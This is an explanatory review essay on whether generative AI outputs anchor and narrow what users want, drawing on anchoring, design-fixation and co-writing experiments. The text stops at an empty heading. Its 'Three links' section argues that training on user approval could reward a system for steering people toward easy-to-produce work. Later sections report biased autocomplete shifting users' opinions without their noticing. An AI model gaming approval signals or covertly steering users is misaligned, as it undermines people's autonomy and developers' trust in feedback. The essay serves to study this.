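# Whether generative AI outputs anchor and narrow what users end up wanting

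## What would it mean for an AI output to change what someone wants?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, web pages and computer code from a written request, or prompt. A user's goal is what they want the finished work to be, including requirements they never put in the prompt. People often write the prompt before they have settled on a goal. The system fills in whatever they left open, and the first result gives them something definite to react to. They may then stay close to that result, and may even come to want something like it. Developers often train these systems on users' approval, so training could also reward a system for moving people toward work that is easy to produce.

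Suppose a baker wants an odd, hand-drawn website for her shop, with loaves in ink and a wobbly map of the street. She types two sentences into a generative system and gets back a polished standard page with a big photograph across the top, three boxes under it and a contact form. An hour later, she is asking only for warmer colours. Does she still want the hand-drawn site?

Perhaps she discovered a better goal. She may have seen from a real page that her customers mostly want to check the opening hours quickly on their phones, and that a wobbly map would get in their way. People learn what they want by looking at things, and human designers rely on this.

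The baker may instead have settled for the page because she has bread to make. This would be satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough while still preferring something else. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1956 that real decision makers aim for a satisfactory result, not necessarily the best one.

Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a first value, example or draft pulls later judgments toward itself. She would have judged every other possibility against the standard page and never moved far from it. The last explanation, which is probably common, is that she asked for ink drawings, got clip art, and stopped asking because she had learned what the tool cannot do.

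Now suppose that someone offers her the original site, free and well made.

| Explanation | Has her goal changed? | Her answer to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Yes, for reasons she can give | She declines, and would decline whichever site she had seen first |
| Satisficing | No | She accepts |
| Anchoring | Yes, at least for now | She declines, or wants it closer to the page she has; had she seen the drawn site first, she would be adjusting that one |
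| Learning the tool's limits | No, only her requests have | She accepts, once she believes the offer |

Both conditions in the offer matter because without them she could refuse the drawn site even if her goal hadn't changed. She might be too tired to spend another evening on it, or she might think it came out badly. With effort and quality ruled out as reasons, her answer shows whether her goal changed or she merely accepted the result.

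It does not separate everything. She turns down the drawn site under both discovery and anchoring, so telling those two apart takes a change in what she sees first, or a second baker who starts from the other end. Satisficing and learning also look alike from outside, but telling her that the tool can draw in ink after all would help distinguish them. If she had wrongly given up on it, she would ask for it again, whereas if she had decided that the improvement was not worth another hour, the news would change little. Real cases will mix these, and whether a changed goal leaves her worse off is a separate question.

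### Anchors and examples

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the classic demonstration of anchoring. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower, then adjusted the number up or down to reach an estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent for the group that started from 10 and 45 percent for the group that started from 65. The gap between the estimates was therefore more than a third as large as the gap between the arbitrary starting numbers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

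An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work on a problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product, shown to one group as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, and to the other as the same numbers from 8 down to 1. The median guesses were 512 and 2,250, and the true answer is 40,320. The researchers thought the students had multiplied the first few numbers, run out of time, and adjusted too little from that partial result. The baker's page resembles this case more than it resembles the wheel, because it is a start on her own problem and carries some real information about how a bakery site might look.

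The anchoring effect has replicated very well for estimates of fact. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) retested thirteen published psychology effects in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 participants, and the anchoring questions gave some of the largest effects. But an estimate, such as a guess about the United Nations, differs from a want because people who give a poor estimate would presumably be glad to hear the right one.

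Design research comes closer to the baker's case. Smith's *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* describes experiments that Jansson and Smith published in 1991 on design fixation, the continued reuse of an example's features when other options would work. Engineering students designed a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or an inexpensive, spill-proof coffee cup. Half of them saw a sample design first. The two groups produced equal numbers of ideas, but the students who had seen the sample used its features in their own designs far more often.

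They copied its faults too. The sample measuring cup lacked an overflow device it needed, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out. With the coffee cup, the experimenters pointed out that the sample's straw and mouthpiece were flaws and forbade them, but students who had seen the sample drew them anyway. A final experiment found the same effect in professional engineers. The groups seem to have been small. 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023) gives 15 and 16 students for the measuring cup and 13 professionals, but it is an anonymous outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site and not a reliable source.

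The fixation in the coffee cup experiment does not look like a change of goal. The students knew that the brief ruled out straws, and nothing suggests that they had come to want them. They were failing at a goal that the experimenters held fixed. So an example can shape the work without changing the goal. Nobody holds the baker's brief fixed, which may matter a good deal. She is both client and designer, so if the three boxes become part of her idea of the site, there may be no written rule against boxes to remind her that she once wanted something else.

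Smith draws on the study of memory to explain why examples stay in mind. Recalling an item makes it easier to recall again, which makes alternatives harder to recall, and people cannot put the example out of mind by trying. In a related experiment from 1993, he and two colleagues asked people to invent creatures for an Earth-like planet. Some participants first saw three sample creatures, all with four legs, two antennae and a tail. Their own creatures had those features more often than the control group's, even when participants were told to make theirs as different from the samples as possible.

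Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, are less sure that examples narrow people's ideas involuntarily. They point out that people usually produce common ideas first, and that an example containing a common idea stops them from offering it as their own. A group shown examples can then look less varied simply because the examples already included the easy answers. In one of their earlier studies, half of the participants saw examples at the start and half saw them after twenty minutes of work. The first group covered fewer kinds of solution. Designers also reuse parts on purpose because those parts work, so someone who keeps a feature of an AI output, such as a contact form, may be making a sensible choice.

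Perttula and Liikkanen add that the fixation experiments usually stopped after three or four ideas per person, too early to learn whether the effect wears off. They also report that Purcell and colleagues, using the same design problems, found fixation only where the example relied on principles from the designer's own field. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to the examples and covered fewer categories, yet their ideas were more novel. Examples seem to lead people to explore fewer kinds of ideas in more depth, which could suit the baker or not, depending on which kinds they are.

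### Preferences that people build as they answer

All of this assumes that the baker started with a definite goal, which the page could then change or leave alone. Many psychologists doubt that people have such goals. Slovic argues that when a choice is complex and unfamiliar, people often construct a preference while someone is asking for it, and that the way they are asked affects the answer. He illustrates this with a joke about a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them."

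His main evidence is the preference reversal. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average:

- (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9
- (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

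People split about evenly when asked to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, but about 88 percent priced the long shot higher when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher, so which bet people preferred depended on the question. Two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit the finding and tested thirteen possible objections, but the effect persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

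Describing a website in a prompt and reacting to a finished page are also two different ways of drawing out a preference, and we have no particular reason to expect the same answer from both. Slovic's account probably fits a baker commissioning her first site, because she has little chance to repeat the choice and nobody penalises her for being inconsistent.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) connected anchoring with constructed preference. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the highest price they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared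 with $16 in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The title refers to this combination of nearly arbitrary prices and a stable ranking of products.

The students may not have known the products well, so the researchers also tested an experience that people could sample in full, an unpleasant noise played over headphones. They asked how much money people would need to hear it again. In one experiment with 132 participants, some first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest were given no price. On average, the 10-cent group then demanded about 40 cents, the 50-cent group about 60, and the group given no price about 44. The groups' demands did not converge over nine rounds of hearing and pricing the noise.

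Another of the noise experiments is the most relevant to first drafts. Forty-four students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested price. The prices rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 10 for the other, so by the last noise everyone had seen the same three prices. If the latest price mattered most, the rising group should have asked for more. Instead, it asked for 45 cents and the falling group asked for 63. The first price had more influence than the later ones, even though it came with a different noise. This may not be true of drafts, but if it is, a better second draft would not fully undo the effect of the first.

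Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the 132-person noise experiment and found a much weaker effect, so the evidence for anchored prices is weaker than the evidence for anchored estimates. In a version of the original experiment with 90 students and longer noises, those with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average and those with low ones $3.55. But the anchor made no detectable difference to where the students ranked the noise in a list of eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test.

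That gives some reason to think the baker's ranking of two sites might be fairly stable if she could see both, but she sees only one. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged each candidate alone preferred the first, while people who saw them side by side preferred the second, because the number of jobs was meaningful only in comparison. It is likewise hard to recognize a page as standard without another page to compare it with.

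Constructed preferences may not last long. Ariely and colleagues wrote of valuations becoming "imprinted" after a first decision, but the noise sessions they timed lasted about 25 minutes. Simon et al. (2008) tracked preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision, and found that they had returned to their starting point after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. On their reading, people construct a preference to make the decision at hand and are not bound by it afterwards. An anchored goal would then be short-lived too. The baker could still publish her site within those 15 minutes and live with it for years, but asking her again a week later would be a simple way to check whether she still wants the same thing.

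In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers report studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If a user also has no prior preference, a first output gives them a goal rather than replacing one. It is easier to tell whether an output changed what the baker wanted, because she started out wanting loaves in ink.

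### One person's range and everyone's results

Narrowing is easy to confuse with homogenisation, but either can happen without the other. Narrowing reduces the range of options that one person considers or wants, while homogenisation makes different people's works more similar.

In a hypothetical case, four bakers are choosing among four website styles: hand-drawn, photographic, all lettering, and the standard template. Each would be happy with the template or either of two other styles. On their own, they each publish a site in a different style. Then they start using a generative system. In one scenario, the system shows each baker a different style first, and each comes to want only the style she saw. In another, it shows everyone the template and they all use it, but each would still be just as happy with either of the other two styles she liked.

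| | Styles each baker would be happy with | Different styles published | Matching pairs of sites, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Narrowing alone | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Homogenisation alone | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Someone who compared only the published sites would worry about the bottom row, even though nobody's wants changed there, and would miss the change in everybody's wants in the middle row. Researchers are likely to have data on the similarity between works because it is much easier to measure than a person's range of wants. To learn about those wants, they have to ask each baker what else she would have liked.

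### Three links

Steering is a systematic tendency of a system to move users' goals in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. The worry about satisfaction training is a worry about steering toward whatever is easy, and it depends on a chain of three claims:

1. A system's outputs move users' goals.
2. The system's choice of output tracks ease of production, meaning how reliably and cheaply it can make an acceptable version of something, measured independently of what the user says.
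3. Training on satisfaction strengthens that choice.

The experiments with the wheel, the coffee cups and the keyboard are relevant only to the first claim, and only by analogy, because none of them involved a generative system. No known study examines all three links in one system.

Some of these links can also hold without the others. If outputs move goals but have nothing to do with ease, the system works like the wheel of fortune, pushing every user but in no common direction. If ease governs the outputs but goals stay the same, the web fills up with standard pages that their owners would readily replace, which is unfortunate but a different problem. A system might also produce standard pages for reasons unrelated to anyone's approval, such as having many of them in its training data. It could still move the baker's goal, but more training on approval would not necessarily make matters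 worse.

The third link depends on what developers can learn from a satisfaction signal, which is a user reaction they treat as a measure of success, such as a thumbs-up or a kept edit. When the page comes back in warmer colours, the baker clicks the thumbs-up. She would click it whether she had found a better goal, settled, been anchored by the first page, or given up on getting an ink-drawn look from the tool. A developer who trains on that click rewards the system equally in all four cases, including the two in which the baker would still take the hand-drawn site if someone offered it.

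## Do early AI outputs fix the direction of creative work?

Since the experiments with the wheel and the coffee cups, researchers have run similar ones with generative AI systems, mostly on drawing and short fiction. They usually compare finished works, which can show that people stayed close to what the AI gave them but not whether they came to want it. A few also kept prompts, sketches or outlines, which are better evidence of what people wanted.

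### Drawing with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, adapted the classic fixation experiments to Midjourney, a text-to-image generator. They gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. The participants had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in it professionally. They all first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers planned to look for in the sketches. Then 20 worked unaided, 20 could use Google Image Search, and 20 could use Midjourney.

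The researchers took four measurements:

- **Fixation:** the share of the robot's 14 features that turned up in a sketch.
- **Fluency:** how many sketches each person made.
- **Variety:** how many kinds of sketch each person made, after raters had sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds.
- **Originality:** the share of other participants who drew nothing of the same kind.

Converting their model's estimates into everyday units gives roughly the following, with the probability that the aid did any harm in brackets:

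| Compared with no aid | Midjourney | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Robot features in a typical sketch | 35%, up from 24% (99%) | 33%, up from 24% (98%) |
| Number of sketches | A fifth fewer (76%) | Two fifths fewer (98%) |
| Kinds of sketch beyond the first | A quarter fewer (86%) | A third fewer (92%) |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.03 lower (97%) | 0.01 lower (80%) |

People using Midjourney and people using image search both copied the robot more, and to nearly the same degree, so most of the effect may come from looking at pictures of any kind. The paper concludes that Midjourney users did worse than image search users on fluency and variety, but its estimates are lower for image search on both.

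The prompts help explain the copying. Participants wrote 117 of them, averaging three and a half words, and 57 percent contained "robot", "chatbot" or a near match. Of the 468 resulting pictures, 44 percent showed humanoid robots much like the example. When the latest pictures had more of the example's features, the next sketch tended to have more of them too (a correlation of 0.56). The pictures may have shaped the sketches, but participants who already had a robot in mind would also ask for robots and draw robots, which would produce the same correlation.

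The experiment tested whether AI pictures free people from an example that someone else gave them, and on the whole they did not. The fixation score would miss people becoming anchored on the AI's own pictures. One participant typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces, all close to what Midjourney had produced. Those sketches score low on fixation because they look little like the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, but they illustrate it with individual cases and did not measure how common it was. The AI pictures don't anchor everyone, since another participant started from dragons, moved on to a robot Einstein and finished with an abstract shape.

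The sketches show some of the options each person considered, but not their goals, because the researchers wrote the brief and never asked anyone which avatar they wanted to end up with.

### Stories that begin with an AI idea

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), the possible anchor was a story idea from the AI. In the experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote without AI. Others could press a button for a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and some of these writers could request up to five. No one could write their own prompts or paste an idea into their story.

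Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Compared with writing alone, access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4 percent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 percent. Usefulness ratings, which covered qualities such as suiting the audience and being publishable, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 percent. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a test of verbal creativity.

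The stories also grew more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this by turning each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare texts for meaning and style. On a 100-point scale, access to one idea brought stories 0.87 points closer to the average of their group, and access to five brought them 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small on that scale, but each is about a tenth of the roughly 8-point range covered by the unaided stories.

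Writers with access to AI ideas also produced stories about 5 percent closer to the AI's first suggestion than unaided stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. The researchers describe this as anchoring to some extent. Part of the gap could be a general drift toward the sort of thing GPT-4 writes. Comparing each story with ideas GPT-4 gave other writers would have helped separate that drift from anchoring on the first suggestion.

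Even if the writers' stories closely followed the AI's idea, that would not show whether the idea replaced one of their own, because nobody recorded what they had in mind before they requested it. A finished story about pirates would look the same whether the writer had started with no story in mind and gained a goal, or had given up a plan to write a quiet story about a lighthouse keeper.

A later extension of the experiment suggests that the convergence depends on how varied the AI's ideas are. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers prompted a model to take on ten different personas and generated 300 plots. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as diverse as those of people working alone. This doesn't tell us whether any single writer became less anchored, because each may have stayed close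 to the plot they saw, and the stories would still differ because the plots did. Varied suggestions could therefore leave anchoring in place while removing the similarity between stories that researchers usually look for as a sign of it.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied the point at which the AI entered the work. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and, on a second day, another with ChatGPT 3.5, by now a very old model. On that second day they assigned the students at random to three ways of working. The table gives the average similarity between each story and the others in its group, where 1 would mean identical:

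| Way of working | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Alone, on the first day | 0.647 |
| Student plans, AI drafts and edits | 0.710 |
| Student and AI work together throughout | 0.743 |
| AI does everything, student approves or rejects | 0.779 |

The researchers suggest that writers anchored on the AI's standard suggestions. That explanation is a stretch for the students in the bottom row, who were told not to contribute any ideas. The similarity of their stories may mostly reflect how ChatGPT writes without human ideas. The stories that students planned themselves are more informative, because the AI came in only after the students had settled on a plot. These stories were still more alike than the unaided ones. Everyone wrote the unaided stories first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that an AI draft can make works more similar without changing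 what their writers set out to do.

Some students in the AI-led group wrote afterwards that the story had "diverged" from their vision, or that they were "far from proud of" it. Students who complained that the story had diverged still had their original vision, but the instructions had pushed them into accepting something else, which is closer to satisficing than to a change of goal. But the students wrote these comments after the task, and Hosanagar and Ahn did not measure goals before or during it.

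### When the alternative is other people's ideas

One large experiment found the opposite effect on diversity. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, collected 3,414 responses from 844 volunteers, who thought of creative uses for a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before answering, each person ranked a set of examples by creativity. Some sets held only ideas from earlier participants, while others mixed in a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label. Each new answer became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

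People's answers differed more from one another when they saw many AI ideas. The effect size was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value is higher. Seeing only a few AI ideas made little or no difference. The answers were no more creative in any group, as scored by a language model.

The difference probably comes from the comparison groups. People who saw only human examples were copying one another, and their answers grew more alike as each chain went on. AI ideas from outside the chain seem to have interrupted this. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw no examples, so they weren't copying one another. The two results are compatible if AI suggestions add variety to a group that is already converging and reduce it among people who would otherwise have worked alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues also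 note that their participants only saw AI ideas and never worked with the system.

None of this is evidence against anchoring in individuals. Each person submitted only one idea per object, so there is no record of the other uses they considered, and an idea for using a tire is hardly a goal that people care much about.

This much variation in results isn't surprising. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier work covers only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* cites a meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration in general that also found large variation. The benefits depended on what the humans and the AI were each good at and how people combined their contributions.

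### Do people challenge a good first draft?

People may stay close to an AI's first output because it has changed what they want, or because they want to avoid more work. In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) offers a more elaborate explanation based on metacognition, keeping track of one's own thinking by setting goals, checking progress and judging results.

On this account, people who use AI regularly get better at predicting what it will produce and at polishing the result, because the tool gives them instant feedback on both. They get much less practice at deciding what they want before they prompt, exploring other directions, judging originality, or reflecting on the work afterwards. A vague goal leads to a generic prompt, and the output is good enough that the user sees no reason to look further. Each user is pleased with the polished result and can't see that other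 users got something similar.

Mikeda presents this as a framework that still needs testing. It depends in part on a claim, which Mikeda attributes to Medeiros and colleagues (2025), that AI suggestions lead people to settle early on the kinds of solution they see first, and that users are reluctant to challenge a high-quality first output. If true, this would be close to the anchoring the baker may have experienced. But Mikeda gives no sample size or measure for the claim, and misstates the co-authors of at least one other study in the reference list. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, cite the same article for a different point, that AI help may weaken people's creativity once it is taken away. Anyone relying on the claim would need to check the original article.

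Doshi and Hauser's data provide a small check on whether writers stop at the first AI idea. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, and about a quarter asked for all five. The typical writer therefore looked past the first idea, although asking for another took only a click.

In a much better test, Jo and Raghavan asked 200 people to write a story of 250 to 350 words and another 400 to write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each trial, half of the participants had an AI assistant, GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise use as they liked.

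The researchers also varied the reward. In both the AI and no-AI groups, they told half of the participants that bonuses would go to the most original entries. They told the rest that anyone who met a standard of technical quality could earn a bonus. For stories, that meant organization and correct writing, and for pitches, clarity and complete product information. If AI-assisted writing is all alike because people put in little effort, paying for originality should make it more varied.

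Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft, 91 percent of them in the story trial and 83 percent in the pitch trial. The drafts were strikingly alike, with many of the stories opening as the narrator woke up. Then people edited them. The next table shows how much more alike the AI-assisted texts were than unaided texts written for the same reward, using one of the researchers' seven embedding measures:

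| | Extra similarity in first AI drafts | Extra similarity in final texts | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, paid for quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Stories, paid for originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Pitches, paid for quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |
| Pitches, paid for originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |

The shares in the last column have margins of error of about 20 percentage points. Among people with AI, those paid for originality wrote clearly more varied pitches than those paid for quality on six of the seven measures. Stories mostly showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

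The reward seems to have changed what people did with the drafts more than what they asked for. The first drafts were about equally similar under either reward, and the two groups' stories began to diverge around 12 minutes in, when people were moving from drafting to editing. In the story trial, people paid for originality spent up to 50 percent more time writing prompts but gained little from it. Another AI model rated their texts somewhat lower on technical quality, but weaker writing does not explain the extra variety, because among pitches with the same quality score, those written for originality were still more varied.

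Laziness may explain the convergence, but participants who were paid for quality also had a financial reason to keep a competent AI draft. Their instructions said that originality would not count, and the pitch rubric rewarded them for covering the camera's features, so keeping the draft was a sensible way to earn the bonus. Story writers with AI also worked for almost as long as those without it (18.6 minutes against 20.6). The trials show that people can move away from a first draft when they have a reason to, which does not quite show that they were being lazy before.

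People who drop a draft as soon as someone pays them to be different were probably not very attached to it. That fits the idea that they had accepted the draft better than the idea that their goal had changed. But the bonus gave them a new goal, much as a design brief does, and nobody is paying the baker to be original. Some extra similarity also remained in the stories of people who were trying to stand out. The participants who invented creatures for another planet had the same trouble when told to avoid the examples.

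Jo and Raghavan then traced how much of each final text came word for word from the AI. Most people kept either a lot or very little. In the story trial, those who kept little wrote stories about as varied as the unaided ones, even though they had usually asked for a full draft and read it. If seeing a draft fixed the direction of the work, their stories should have converged too. However, people chose how much to keep, and those who kept little may have started with firm ideas. Those who kept a lot reported more experience writing with AI (1.84 versus 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). Mikeda's account would predict that, but experienced users may also be better at getting a draft they like.

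The trials provide less evidence about strong first outputs, because participants were often unhappy with the drafts. One complained that a draft wasn't "quite like what I had hoped for", so that participant still had in mind what they wanted. Today's best models write much better than GPT-5 mini, and people may find it harder to abandon a draft they like immediately.

The story trial came close to recording goals. Before anyone had access to AI, all participants spent up to five minutes outlining their character, setting, conflict and ending. They could refer to the outline while they wrote, which may have helped them stick to it. The researchers compared outlines between people to check that the groups were equally varied at the start, but did not compare each person's outline with their finished story. That comparison would show who dropped their plan after reading the AI's draft. Asking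 those people whether they would rather have written the story they outlined or the one they finished would help to show whether their goal had changed or they had just accepted the draft.

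## Do suggested sentences and drafts change what writers set out to say?

In an opinion essay, the goal includes the point the writer means to make. Researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they write, then compare the answers with the finished text. Doshi and Hauser had no such comparison for the short stories they studied. The experiments on opinion writing cover both autocomplete, which suggests the next sentence or so while someone types, and chatbots that draft or revise a whole essay.

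### How writers react to autocomplete

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what people do with autocomplete. Participants wrote a short statement about the effect of social media on society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. Whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested more text at the cursor, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The assistant ran on a model based on GPT-3, now several generations old. To make any influence easy to see, the researchers gave some people a version that favoured social media and others a version that criticised it. They acknowledge that more neutral tools may have weaker effects.

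The researchers interviewed 19 people straight after they wrote, playing back each session and pausing it to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant, including 462 in which people wrote without AI.

From their interviews, Bhat and colleagues describe a process they call reactive writing. Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant on, a suggestion often appeared before they had finished, and they stopped to read it, a step the researchers call attention capture. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

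Next, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, mostly based on whether they agree with it. Many people accepted sentences they would not have written, as long as the sentences didn't contradict what they planned to say. Some admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise, and two eventually accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

After accepting a suggestion, participants shortened sentences, swapped in their own words and added examples from their lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One participant accepted two general sentences in favour of social media, then wrote about personal experience to explain why they had said so. Even a rejected suggestion could redirect an essay. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant felt driven to argue with it.

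The clearest example of a changed plan came from participant P15, who had intended to write "more on the positives" of social media. The critical assistant kept suggesting points about fake news, mental health and harassment. P15 had not planned to discuss any of these, but accepted the suggestions because "they weren't wrong", and reworded them to avoid copying.

Writers can agree with a suggested sentence even if it doesn't belong in their essay. Most people presumably believe both that social media keeps old friends in touch and that it spreads false news. They could agree with everything either assistant suggested and, depending on which one they used, finish with opposite essays without changing their minds about any fact. P15 may have remembered problems that really did matter more, which would be discovery, or may just have followed the assistant. To find out, someone would have to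 offer P15 the essay on the positives as well.

The writers mostly felt in control because they could always delete or change what they had accepted. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral stance and "was fine with it" because they could take the text back.

### Suggested topics in the finished essays

In the logged sessions, people with the assistant took 31 percent of their text from it on average. They finished only about 20 seconds, or roughly 7.5 percent, sooner than people without it, who needed 269 seconds. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds. From the pauses in the unaided sessions, the researchers estimated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds even if nobody had stopped to read them. People probably spent the other 40 seconds or so reading and judging them.

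Bhat and colleagues then used language models to help sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. The positive assistant mostly raised topics such as global connection and access to news, while the critical one raised addiction, bullying and loneliness. The essays followed the same pattern. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text people wrote with it.

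Some of that is simply accepted text, so the researchers also looked at the words people typed themselves:

| | Whole essay | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a topic's share of the text, for each extra percentage point of the suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion on it | 4 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

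The last two rows probably overstate the influence of the suggestions. The assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who began by writing about loneliness would tend to see more suggestions about loneliness. Suggestions and essays would then be correlated even if the suggestions had no effect. Bhat and colleagues describe the work as "not strictly causal".

The comparison between the two assistants is sounder because people were randomly assigned to them. It also resembles the test that would separate discovery from anchoring in the baker's case, which was to change what she saw first. People with the positive assistant wrote more about connection, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, so the assistant they got affected what they said.

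### Opinions after the essay

An essay can still misrepresent its writer's views, because the writer may have let the AI's points stand to finish a paid task. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), who collected the logs for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, also surveyed participants' attitudes after they wrote, which helps show whether they held the views in their essays. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that more than 1,500 people took part. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

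Writers whose views shift toward an AI's suggestions might just have found its arguments convincing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. The first tested this explanation by having 1,485 people write about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that argued for testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

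Afterwards, the autocomplete group's attitudes were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group's, on a five-point scale. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. So the arguments alone don't seem to account for the whole shift, although a list read once before writing is easier to forget than a suggestion that appears mid-sentence.

About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Their shift is more impressive because people who refuse every suggestion are presumably the ones who disagree with them most. It also means the amount of AI text in an essay is a poor guide to how much the AI influenced its writer.

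In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. A participant writing about the death penalty, for example, might see a suggestion that opposed it, according to Scientific American. People who saw the biased suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions toward the views in the suggestions, while the control group did not shift. Most of those exposed to the suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it immediately afterwards made no difference.

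Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or think of the AI's arguments more easily. In the first two, writing the essay changes the opinion. That would fit how P15 and others put the AI's points in their own words. Bhat and colleagues also cite research on self-persuasion that finds people are influenced more by arguments they produce or elaborate themselves than by someone else's.

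Suggested wording can also affect decisions. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which people used AI suggestions to write evaluations of two candidates, John and Jennifer, and then made decisions about them. They offered Jennifer significantly less money than John when the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions for Jennifer used words about confidence and analytical skill. Many people would welcome that change, but the wording produced it without any attempt to persuade the evaluators.

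Together, these experiments are good evidence for a version of the first link in the chain, that a system's outputs can change what people want. Someone who has come to support standardized testing will presumably want a different essay about it. But the surveys followed soon after the writing, and nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or months or soon fades, like the preference shifts Simon and colleagues tracked. The researchers also chose the direction of the bias, so the results don't show which way an ordinary assistant would push people, or whether it would push them toward whatever is easy to produce.

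### When a model writes or revises the essay

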